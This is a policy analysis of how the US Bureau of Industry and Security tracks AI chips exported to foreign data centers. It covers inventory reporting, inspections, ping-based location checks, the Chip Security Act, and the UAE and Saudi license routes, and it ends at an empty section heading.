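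For a single site, the equation needs two more terms:

closing stock = opening stock + deliveries + transfers in − transfers out − disposals

At site A this gives 0 + 56 + 0 − 4 − 1 = 51 new racks, and at site B it gives 0 + 28 + 4 − 0 − 0 = 32. BIS would have the delivery figures, but the regulation does not require figures for the other movements. If the operator reported only its total of 83 new racks, an inspector would expect to find 55 or 56 at site A. The building would actually hold 61 racks, because five of the new ones had gone but the ten older ones were also there.

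## How the government can check the reports

If an operator sells chips but keeps reporting them, BIS can't detect it through calculations on the operator's own figures. It needs other evidence, and how useful each kind is depends on what is wrong with the report.

Suppose an operator has received 100 racks of AI chips at site A. Its January report could mislead BIS in three ways:

- Sold racks: the operator has sold ten racks but still reports 100.
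- Hidden racks: it has all 100 but reports 90, so that it can use ten without BIS knowing.
- Moved racks: it sent 30 racks to site B in October, but its report repeats the June figures, with all 100 at A.

The moved racks could be an honest mistake, since the operator may simply have copied its last report. The other two are lies.

### Company records

Under the October 2024 text, BIS reviews the records of operators and their suppliers "on a periodic basis", but the text doesn't specify how often. Operators and suppliers must also open their records whenever BIS asks. An applicant describes its record-keeping system before approval, so BIS should know roughly what records to expect.

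The moved racks would be easy to spot in the operator's records, since an operator that had just forgotten to update its report would have no reason to hide the paperwork for the move. The hidden racks should appear in suppliers' delivery notices. The sold racks would be harder to detect. An operator could destroy the invoice, but it would also have to explain why ten racks stopped appearing in its maintenance and computing logs in October. It could forge the logs too, but forging months of logs is much more work than changing one number in a report.

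An operator writes most of its own records, so reviewing them is a good way to detect carelessness but a weaker way to detect organized fraud.

### Suppliers' figures

The hidden racks are the easiest of the three to detect by comparing figures. If suppliers declared 100 racks and the operator reports 90, BIS can ask about the other ten. The operator could avoid this mismatch only if a supplier also lied or if the racks came from someone who didn't report to BIS.

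The same comparison would miss both the sold racks and the moved racks, because the operator's report would still match the deliveries.

BIS made comparisons like this under the early General VEU. In *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Commerce officials said they reviewed each approved company every six months, using public data, the company's own reports and intelligence. Once a company had been receiving shipments for six months, they added customs filings and data from US exporters. The End-User Review Committee could then decide whether to send inspectors. BIS already received regular extracts of the customs data from the Census Bureau, so it would not need a new system to do the same for data centers. But the October 2024 text doesn't commit BIS to any such schedule.

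### On-site reviews

Every applicant must submit a signed statement on its letterhead agreeing to let US officials inspect its premises. The signatory must have the authority to bind the company. The committee also considers this agreement when it decides whether to approve the applicant.

An inspector who counts the racks could catch all three errors. In the case of the sold racks, the inspector would find 90 at site A instead of 100. In the case of the hidden racks, the inspector would find 100 instead of 90, if shown every hall. In the case of the moved racks, the inspector would find only 70 at site A and the rest at site B. Inspectors would do best to visit both sites on the same day, because an operator with enough warning could truck racks from one to the other and have them counted twice.

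The October 2024 text does not specify a number of visits, a notice period or a right to choose which rooms to see. BIS could include these terms in an approval letter.

Counting racks won't show whether someone has removed chips from inside them, but inspectors need not open every server. If an operator lists each chip by serial number, they can check a random sample. When a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is approximately:

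1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of the reported chips are missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one missing. The sample can be nearly the same size for a site with 50,000 chips as for one with 5,000. But the October 2024 text does not require a list of serial numbers, and without one an operator could show the inspector a spare chip in place of a missing one.

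An inspection doesn't always include counting the goods. Under Commerce's guidelines for checks on ordinary licenses, as GAO described them in 2008, agents had to inspect the goods or the records of what had happened to them, and verify that the goods were at the right facility. GAO considered the VEU program's on-site reviews more comprehensive, but Commerce had not yet written procedures for them.

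### The dispute over inspections in China

The General VEU nearly failed because of its inspections. BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. The committee visited none of them beforehand, because its members already knew the companies from their licensing history.

In the same month, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The five companies had promised to accept visits, but their government could now block those visits. China also asked the US Commerce Department not to approve more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms.

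GAO found that on-site reviews were discretionary, although Commerce had called them critical to the program. In April 2008, Commerce circulated draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit, but the agencies still had not agreed on them in September. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know how a review would work.

As a stopgap, Commerce tried to make inspections possible by using a 2004 agreement with China on checks of licensed goods. It therefore asked the approved companies to obtain statements from the Chinese government about their purchases, which the VEU rules did not require. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers had kept using ordinary licenses instead of the authorization to avoid the extra work.

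GAO recommended suspending the program in China until there was an agreement and a set of procedures. Commerce objected that the 2004 agreement was sufficient and that it already had procedures. GAO replied that those procedures were for individual licenses.

The US government then used the threat of suspension to press for an agreement. In December 2008 a Commerce official told The Washington Times (2008) that the program would be "fixed or ended" before the administration left office on 20 January. The official doubted that China would give way in time. But on 13 January, BIS (2009) announced an agreement on procedures and the full implementation of the program. Commerce officials later told GAO that on-site reviews had begun. The agreement is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors may arrive unannounced or count equipment.

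A company's consent was therefore not enough in China. The data center authorization excludes China, but a government in the Gulf could impose the same kind of ban.

### Assurances from the host government

In October 2024, BIS wanted safety and security assurances from host governments. These could prevent such a dispute if they included access for inspectors. The committee also considers whether the host country supports the international groups that coordinate export controls.

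A government's promise does not contain a chip count, so it would not expose any of the three false reports. The host government could still help find the sold racks. Its customs service may have a record of them leaving the country, and its police can enter a warehouse that US officials can't. But the October 2024 text does not require the host to share customs data or search for missing chips, and a government that badly wants a domestic AI industry may not search thoroughly.

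The January 2025 amendment made the host government's role more formal. An operator could get a national authorization only if the host government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose that authorization if either government withdrew. Every national operator in the country would therefore have had a reason to want the host government to cooperate.

### How many inspections BIS can carry out

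One measure of BIS's capacity is the number of end-use checks it completes in China. In January 2024 a senior BIS enforcement official said the agency had completed over 130 there in a year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Before that, China had not allowed any checks for more than two years. The change followed an October 2022 policy that let BIS put a company on the Entity List if the agency could not complete a check within 60 days.

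The number of visits therefore depends on access as well as staff. BIS has also made fewer visits than it has sometimes planned. From 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them called for a check after shipment. That is about 150 checks a year for one type of goods, more than BIS seems to have carried out for all goods in China in the year after the new policy. GAO reported that checks on this equipment were limited, but Commerce would not let GAO publish the number.

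BIS expected about ten data center operators to apply, and each would report twice a year. Visiting every operator after each report would take about 20 visits a year, which looks feasible compared with 130 in China alone. But counting thousands of chips in several halls takes longer than checking one machine at a factory, and inspectors who work in China can't easily cover Abu Dhabi as well.

Commerce once hoped that the General VEU would free up staff by reducing license applications. But the director of its Office of Technology Evaluation told GAO that applications were increasing every year, so any staff time this saved might only keep oversight at its existing level.

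### Suspension and revocation

BIS can suspend or revoke all or part of an authorization. That threat gives an operator a reason to report honestly and admit inspectors, though it doesn't reveal a false inventory. An operator that depends on a steady supply of new chips would lose much more than the price of ten racks if it lost its authorization.

The threat would weaken once the operator had all the chips it wanted. General VEU status does not expire, as US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* explains, and the October 2024 text sets no expiry date for data center authorizations either. BIS therefore has no regular occasion to demand a new count before deliveries can continue.

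The committee has removed subsidiaries of three large companies, Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, from the list. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS reported only the committee's decision and did not accuse the companies of a violation. BIS published the notice on 2 September 2025 and made the removals effective on 31 December. A data center operator with 120 days' warning could bring forward its orders and fill its halls before the deadline.

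BIS expected those three removals to add 1,000 license applications a year, so revoking a large customer's status also creates work for the agency.

Revocation could also make installed chips harder to track. It stops new deliveries under the authorization but leaves the old chips in place, and a company that has lost its authorization could argue that it no longer has to report. BIS might then stop receiving inventories from an operator it had caught lying. BIS would be more likely to keep receiving reports if it suspended deliveries to one site and left the rest of the authorization in force.

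### Locating a chip by signal delay

In the January 2025 amendment to Supplement No. 8, BIS suggested that applicants for a national authorization could use "ping times to nearby secure servers" to verify that their chips had stayed in the country.

A ping is a short message that calls for a reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time between message and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

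maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an operator claims that a chip is in Abu Dhabi, but a trusted server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of Singapore. A reply from Abu Dhabi, about 5,900 kilometers away, would take at least 39 milliseconds, so the claim must be false.

A server in Abu Dhabi could support a true claim about where a chip is. A reply in 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometers, which rules out China. Ruling out Iran, another country under a US arms embargo, would require a reply in less than about 1.6 milliseconds, because its coast is about 235 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is usually closer than the maximum distance the formula gives.

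A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is. If the Abu Dhabi server waits 45 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be 6,750 kilometers away or across the street on a congested network. Repeated slow replies would be a good reason to send an inspector.

The method also can't pinpoint a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Ping times therefore wouldn't reveal that the racks had moved if sites A and B were in the same city.

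Pings also don't show how many chips an operator has. An operator that had sold ten of its 100 racks could ping only the remaining 90, and every reply would be fast. To find the missing chips, BIS would need a list of all the chips and a way for each to prove its identity, so that one chip could not answer for another. BIS would still miss any racks the operator left off the list.

Even if BIS had enforced the amendment, it would not have received the measurements automatically. Applicants only had to give an overview of their ability to verify where the chips were, and this requirement did not apply to applicants for universal status.

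### The January 2025 guidelines

The amendment also added guidelines for data center operators, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which would have made false inventories much harder to hide. BIS never enforced them, and they ended with the rest of the amendment in November 2026. They remain the most detailed plan BIS has published for accounting for AI chips in foreign data centers.

| Subject | October 2024 text | Supplement No. 10 |
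|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Eligible items received, with no set unit | Quantities and types of AI chips, by facility |
| Chips that leave or fail | No separate entry | Loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale |
| Delivery | Dates of receipt | An inspection or inventory on receipt, and a 30-day deadline for reporting theft, loss or tampering |
| Disposal | No procedure | A procedure that others can verify |
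| Due dates | 15 January and 15 July | 1 February and 1 August |

The entry for relocation and resale would have filled the largest gap in the stock equation. Under the October 2024 text, an operator could leave out a sale and later say the form was ambiguous. To hide a sale under Supplement No. 10, the operator would have had to omit it from the entry meant for it, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

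The wording had a serious flaw, however. BIS asked for a count of chips installed in all facilities "except" those in Macau, countries under a US arms embargo, and countries outside its group of close partners. Read literally, this covers only the close partners and omits places such as the United Arab Emirates. It was probably a drafting error, because the next paragraph of the BIS text requires the operator's total computing power everywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries.

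The guidelines also gave BIS a reason to check the count, because it needed reliable worldwide totals for each company to enforce limits on where companies put their AI computing power. A company with universal status that was based in a close partner country could not put more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside that group, or more than 25 percent in all such countries together. US companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

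To prevent theft and diversion, operators had to agree on a shipment security plan with the chip supplier, use vetted shipping companies and document who held the chips at each stage. They could not transfer chips to companies based in embargoed countries without permission. Data centers had to vet staff, protect against tampering and seizure, and have either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. BIS also banned windows in the server core areas.

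An accredited outside assessor would have certified the cybersecurity measures every year. The assessor did not have to count chips, but BIS could audit records and facilities. Operators had to keep their records for five years. Penalties for breaking the rules included losing VEU status in one country or worldwide, and being refused further chips or licenses.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips whether or not their owner has a VEU authorization. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk, the House bill would have required a way to verify the chips' location within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered product, with its current location and end user.

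A version offered as an amendment in June 2026 (U.S. House, 2026) allows a year and has a narrower purpose. It would require each exported chip product to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether the product has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". A chip in an undeclared building in a permitted country might pass that test, even though it would be missing from any map of computing power.

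The mechanism can be outside the chip. An earlier U.S. House draft allowed regular on-site audits or inventories, certifications by US companies that keep secure control of the chips, and ping-based checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes much the same three options in the November version of the bill. A data center VEU already agrees to inspections and inventories, so it might be able to comply without much new technology.

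The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the defense bill as of 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

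Supporters of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) say it would make smuggling harder and carry out the Trump administration's plan for location verification. In the bill's text, the sponsors also argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to more partner countries. BIS offered data center operators a similar bargain in October 2024.

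The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the conversations.

The other objection is about security. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported in August Nvidia's argument that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a chip can answer a ping without having one. A badly designed location check could still create a weakness, which is a reason to let outside experts test it.

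### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's recent conduct makes it harder to accept that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and Nvidia says it will also continue its own checks at customers' sites. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

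The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). BIS could use it to detect the sold racks by comparing the chips that respond with Nvidia's sales records and asking about every missing chip. Broken or switched-off chips would not respond either, so someone would still have to visit.

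Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement. It also did not say what would happen to a customer that refused or whether BIS would receive the data outside an audit. According to Voltgrid News, which cites the technology site Tech Times, a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a chip's location. The software relies on signed identity reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and everything older.

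## How many data centers the authorization covers

Reports and inspections under the authorization cover only data centers that BIS has approved. When BIS created the authorization on 2 October 2024, it expected ten applications. The public VEU list contained no data centers that day, since all eleven companies on it held the older General type of authorization. It is unconfirmed whether BIS has approved any data centers since then, or how many operators have applied.

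The authorization's legal history makes a low number plausible. BIS rewrote the rules after 103 days, announced four months later that it would not enforce the new version, and left that version in the regulations for another 18 months.

### Counting from the public list

The October 2024 text lets suppliers ship only to companies that appear on the VEU list, so BIS can't approve a data center in secret and let it receive chips. BIS also added a column to the list showing the type of authorization. In its online copy, the first entry, for AMD in China, is labeled "General". Counting the data center labels would give the number of approved operators on any date.

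BIS has shortened the list since October 2024. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS removed three entities in December 2024, and BIS announced three more removals in September 2025. If BIS made no other changes, five companies remain, all of the General type. But the September 2025 notice lists only the companies being removed, so it does not rule out that BIS added a data center in a separate notice.

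The list doesn't show pending or refused applications, which section 748.15, in its 2024 wording, doesn't require BIS to publish. A list without data centers could therefore mean that no operator had applied, that applications were still pending, or that BIS had refused them all.

BIS's forecast of ten applications doesn't show how many data centers the authorization covers. The forecast comes from the paperwork estimate in the October 2024 rule, and BIS didn't explain how it arrived at the number or what period it covered. At 29.4 minutes each, ten applications would take 4.9 hours, out of 33,133 hours for the whole license application system, so BIS had little reason to make the forecast precise. BIS also didn't forecast how many applicants would succeed.

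One approval can cover several sites. The entry for Applied Materials, for example, includes depots in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuxi and Wuhan. Ten approved data center operators could therefore have ten sites or several dozen. Counting the lines in the address column would be unreliable, because AMD's entry lists three subsidiaries at only two addresses. An analyst would have to count distinct addresses and then find out which had received any chips.

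### The national and universal types

The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) replaced the single data center authorization with two. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply. Validated end-users would have had to meet baseline security requirements from 15 January 2026.

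The national type was for operators that wanted to build in one country. Under the January 2025 notice to customs filers, *New BIS License Types*, it was open to companies based or located almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The host government also needed an arrangement with the United States.

The universal type was for companies based in the United States or a close partner country. One approval would have let such a company build data centers in many countries, within the limits on how much of its computing power it could put abroad. The company had to tell BIS 60 days before it moved chips from one country to another under the authorization. It also had to notify BIS of data centers it planned in countries its earlier notices had not covered. If a host government withdrew from its arrangement with the United States, BIS could stop the company from operating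 under the authorization in that country.

Universal approvals would have made the public list less useful for counting data centers. A single entry could have covered sites in a dozen countries, and the operator could have given its corporate address instead of the sites' addresses. But BIS would have known more than under the 2024 text, because it would have received the advance notices and a count of chips by facility.

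The same rule would probably have increased the number of applicants. It introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions, so a standing approval would have been useful to operators in many more countries. BIS never enforced that requirement.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS would tell its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future".

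The national and universal types stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because the BIS press release rejecting the rule that created them did not amend the Code. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the press release was a rule, which could have required BIS to submit it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

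BIS came close to issuing a replacement in early 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said it planned to rescind "portions" of the January 2025 changes and create a more streamlined way to deploy US AI technology securely abroad, which left open whether the data center authorization would remain, and in what form.

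BIS had to clarify even the basic license requirements. On 31 May 2026, it issued guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed a license for advanced chips at their sites in other countries. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, wrote that the guidance came at a time of uncertainty about the rules. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips that had arrived contrary to its terms, but the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS had not defined the term.

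Miller & Chevalier explained that BIS considered the older regulations still in place after the informal rescission. An operator could have taken this to include the October 2024 version of the data center authorization. But anyone who looked up the code would have found the later version, from January 2025. The contents page of eCFR's *Title 15* still listed that version's guidelines for data centers, Supplement No. 10, on 17 July 2026, and their full text was still there on 26 August.

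| Period | Data center authorization in the code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 to 12 January 2025 | One type | In force |
| 13 January to 12 May 2025 | National and universal types | In effect, with compliance generally due from 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | National and universal types | BIS not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Wording unconfirmed | AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded |

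### The law since 19 November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded the worldwide license requirement "and other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also describes the rule as formalizing the rescission. The national and universal types of authorization were among those changes, so they very probably no longer exist. It is less clear what section 748.15 now contains in their place.

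The October 2024 wording is the most likely to apply. An agency that rescinds an amendment usually restores the earlier text, and Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as restoring the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS created the data center authorization to ease those requirements for D:1 and D:4.

However, Morrison Foerster describes the rule as removing "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule, and notes that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on some foreign-made products. BIS may also have kept a few of the changes to the data center authorization, such as the count of chips by facility, or it may have dropped the data center type and left only the General VEU. The rule's summary doesn't mention the authorization, so it doesn't confirm or rule out either possibility.

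The November rule lists Part 748, which contains section 748.15, among the regulations it amends, but that doesn't establish whether section 748.15 itself changed. Part 748 also contains the procedures for BIS's lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies, and the rule changed how manufacturers treat chips from designers without that approval. BIS might have amended Part 748 for that reason alone. The amending instructions for Part 748 show which sections changed, and until they are checked, the present wording of section 748.15 is unconfirmed.

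The reporting duty depends on that wording:

- If the October 2024 text is back, an approved operator must report on the second half of 2026 by 15 January 2027.
- If BIS kept the reporting provisions of January 2025, the deadline is 1 February and the operator must count its chips by facility.
- If BIS dropped the data center type, operators have no VEU inventory to file. Companies that reexport goods to General VEUs would still owe BIS an annual report by 15 February, unless BIS changed that too.

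The October 2024 text would also have different effects now than when BIS wrote it. Since November, data centers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could also benefit from it, although many US-based companies there don't need a license. The text forbids approved operators from using their chips for anything restricted by Part 744 of the EAR, where BIS put its new control on remote access. Approval would therefore not exempt a data center from the limits on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

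BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Operators can use the comment period to ask for a data center authorization, or a clearer one.

### Why few operators may have applied

A low number of applications would have several possible causes, and their importance changes with the period.

The original data center authorization lasted only 103 days before BIS replaced it, which is enough to explain an absence of approvals before January 2025. BIS created the General VEU on 19 June 2007 and published its approval of Applied Materials on 19 October, 122 days later. At that pace, BIS would not have approved any data center operator before the rules changed. Data center operators also had to prepare a much longer file and obtain their governments' assurances. The committee had not visited any of the first five General VEU companies, and none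 of them had to write a data center security plan.

This can't explain the following 22 months, when the national and universal types were in the code. The customs system had filing codes for both. The End-User Review Committee was also still active, since it decided in 2025 to remove three companies from the list under the same section of the regulations.

Legal uncertainty is a better explanation for those months, especially after May 2025. An operator would have had to apply under rules that BIS had promised to replace, without knowing what the new rules would require. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $300 million in 2025, and few companies would want to plan a purchase of that size around an approval that might disappear. The May 2026 guidance shows that the uncertainty affected ordinary licenses too, but a company applying for an ordinary license commits to only one transaction and can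 apply again after the rules change.

How much the disclosures put operators off is harder to judge. The 2024 file already covered customers, staff, networks and security. The January 2025 guidelines from BIS asked for considerably more. Applicants had to:

- report shareholdings in the company, and debts it owed, involving anyone based in Macau or an embargoed country, with an exception for some very small stakes;
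- tell the US government about joint ventures and other cooperation with companies based in those places;
- follow US restrictions on investment abroad, even if they were not American; and
- show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment made by companies based in those places.

Operators also needed permission from BIS to train the most advanced models covered by the rule outside the United States and its close partners. A company in the Gulf with Chinese investors and ambitions to train its own models might have found these terms unacceptable. Large US cloud companies would have had less to fear from the terms and could have spread the cost of one application over many deliveries.

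Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported BIS's view that the authorization would reduce "licensing burdens" on industry. Whether it does depends on how often an operator buys chips. If an operator fills a data hall with two or three large orders, two or three license applications could easily be less work than a security plan, a customer list and a report every six months. An operator that adds chips every month for years has much more to gain.

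The General VEU is some evidence that these authorizations don't attract many companies even when the rules are stable. It required less information and fewer reports, yet 17 years after the program began, its list had only eleven companies. The comparison is imperfect because the General VEU was open only to sites in China and India, and some companies had left the list by then. Still, it suggests that ten data center applications was a reasonable forecast and that a hundred would have been surprising.

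Operators also had easier ways to get chips. They could use ordinary licenses, as with the chip sales the US government approved for the United Arab Emirates, or build where they didn't need a license. Until November 2026, a cloud company that wanted capacity in Southeast Asia could generally put its chips in Malaysia without a license, unless it was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would have closed that route for many companies, but it was never applied.

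Legal uncertainty and the easier routes to getting chips together seem to best explain the period after May 2025. An operator had little reason to seek an approval whose legal standing was in doubt when it could get chips without one. The disclosures probably also discouraged companies from applying, but that effect would show mainly in decisions not to apply, which leave no record at BIS.

If the October 2024 wording is back in force, 2027 will be a better test of whether the disclosures deter operators from applying. The rules would be clearer, and operators in five more countries would have a reason to apply. If operators still prefer ordinary licenses, the burden of the disclosures would be a much more convincing explanation.

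## What the government learns about chips sent abroad by other routes

While the legal status of the data center authorization was in doubt, the US government opened other routes for large shipments of AI chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to two companies in the Gulf. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for a group of recipients in the United Arab Emirates. Its November 2026 rule added license requirements for data centers with large Chinese customers and for shipments to five more countries. BIS gets some information through each route, but none is known to require the company holding the chips to report an inventory twice a year, as a data center VEU must.

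### The licenses for G42 and Humain

According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the AI companies G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The AI processor in a GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly two and a half times as many as an H100. If a company ran 35,000 of them in one place at a third of their peak rate, the chips would perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for the training ban that Scher and colleagues propose, in less than ten hours.

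The figure is ambiguous because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two AI processors with a general-purpose one, while the Commerce Department refers to a GB300 as a single chip. At 72 AI processors to a rack, 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks, while 35,000 modules would fill about 972. The word "equivalent" also suggests that a company could buy a different model, and the number of chips would then depend on how the department measures equivalence. BIS's licensing staff presumably know which meaning applies, but outsiders can't get a reliable count from the announcement.

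The approvals depend on G42 and Humain meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about these requirements and would monitor compliance. Some details may therefore have been unsettled when the department announced the approvals. The terms do not appear to be public, so it is unknown whether the companies must count their chips, how often they report, or whether they have agreed to inspections.

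The license files should at least give BIS a better starting point than a VEU application, because they include a quantity. The August 2026 text of the Export Administration Regulations also required the applicant to state the total TPP of each item in an AI chip order. BIS may have removed that requirement in November, because the same paragraph refers to the country limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. Even without the requirement, BIS could calculate the total from the item's model and quantity.

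These figures describe what the companies are allowed to buy. G42 could buy only 20,000 chips, or receive all 35,000 and later move some to another building. Whether BIS would find out depends on the unpublished conditions. BIS may have required a quarterly list of serial numbers, which would be much better than the VEU inventory, or only a notice when each shipment arrived.

BIS does publish conditions when it sets a policy for a whole class of applicants. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Applicants need to see a policy like this to follow it. BIS has less reason to publish the terms for G42 and Humain, which can read them in their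 own licenses.

### License-free chips in the United Arab Emirates

G42 needed its November 2025 license for less than eight months. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains a BIS rule, effective 10 July 2026, that moved the country out of group D:4 and into A:5, a group of close US partners. Under BIS's enforcement policy at the time, that move alone would have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement but exempted:

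- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business; and
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. For any shipment, the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. MGX, an investment company based in the country, is not on the list, although BIS intends to look favorably on license applications for chip sales involving it. BIS will therefore still get applications for those sales, but G42's orders no longer require one. The list sets no limit on how many chips a recipient may buy.

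The approved UAE list is in the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). It is easy to confuse with Supplement No. 8 to Part 748, which lists what a VEU applicant must disclose. A company can ask to join the UAE list by requesting an advisory opinion, as a VEU applicant does. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which vote on VEU applications, have no formal role in this decision.

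BIS could ask an applicant for the UAE list about its sites, customers and security, but the rule does not require documentation on them. An Emirati data center operator that isn't on the list still needs licenses and might qualify for a data center VEU if BIS has restored the 2024 text. It would probably try the UAE list first, because the application is shorter and listed companies don't have to file twice-yearly reports.

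#### Missing addresses

The list has an address column for the two Emirati companies, but as of August 2026 both entries read "[RESERVED]", a placeholder for text that BIS may add later. The table of US companies has no address column, and BIS did not name the individual government agencies.

BIS says in a note that it lists addresses only to help suppliers identify the right company, and that an approved company can receive goods at any of its addresses in the country under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, an exemption for exports to trusted recipients. Oddly, neither G42 nor Core42 is approved to use that exception, since their entries cover only AI chips and related items. But a supplier with no address to check would have little basis for refusing to deliver chips to a new G42 building.

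The government learns much less about where chips are this way than under the data center authorization, which lets suppliers ship only to sites that BIS has approved. G42 could open a new data center and fill it with chips without telling BIS about it.

#### Missing reports

The July rule does not require recipients to report their inventory. In its paperwork estimate, BIS mentions customs filings and records that companies must keep for five years. US exporters generally have to file for goods worth more than $2,500, so a direct shipment of AI servers should leave a customs record.

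A server shipped from a factory in Mexico or Taiwan does not pass through US customs on its way to Abu Dhabi. Under the data center authorization, the company shipping it would have to report the quantity and the recipient to BIS. The July rule does not require this, so a supplier could legally deliver thousands of chips to G42 from a third country without BIS receiving any record. The shipper would have its own records, but BIS would have to know to ask for them.

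BIS made the rule change to strengthen ties with the United Arab Emirates. It expected the change to reduce license applications for all goods by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Each of those applications would have given BIS an address and a quantity.

It is also unclear whether G42's earlier reporting duties still apply. Under the October 2024 text, the conditions on an item stop binding a data center VEU once the item no longer requires a US license. If G42's license works the same way, the July rule may have ended the reporting requirements that the Commerce Department called rigorous in November. If not, G42 may have to report on chips that arrived before July but not on identical ones that arrived later.

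#### Inspections and the April 2027 deadline

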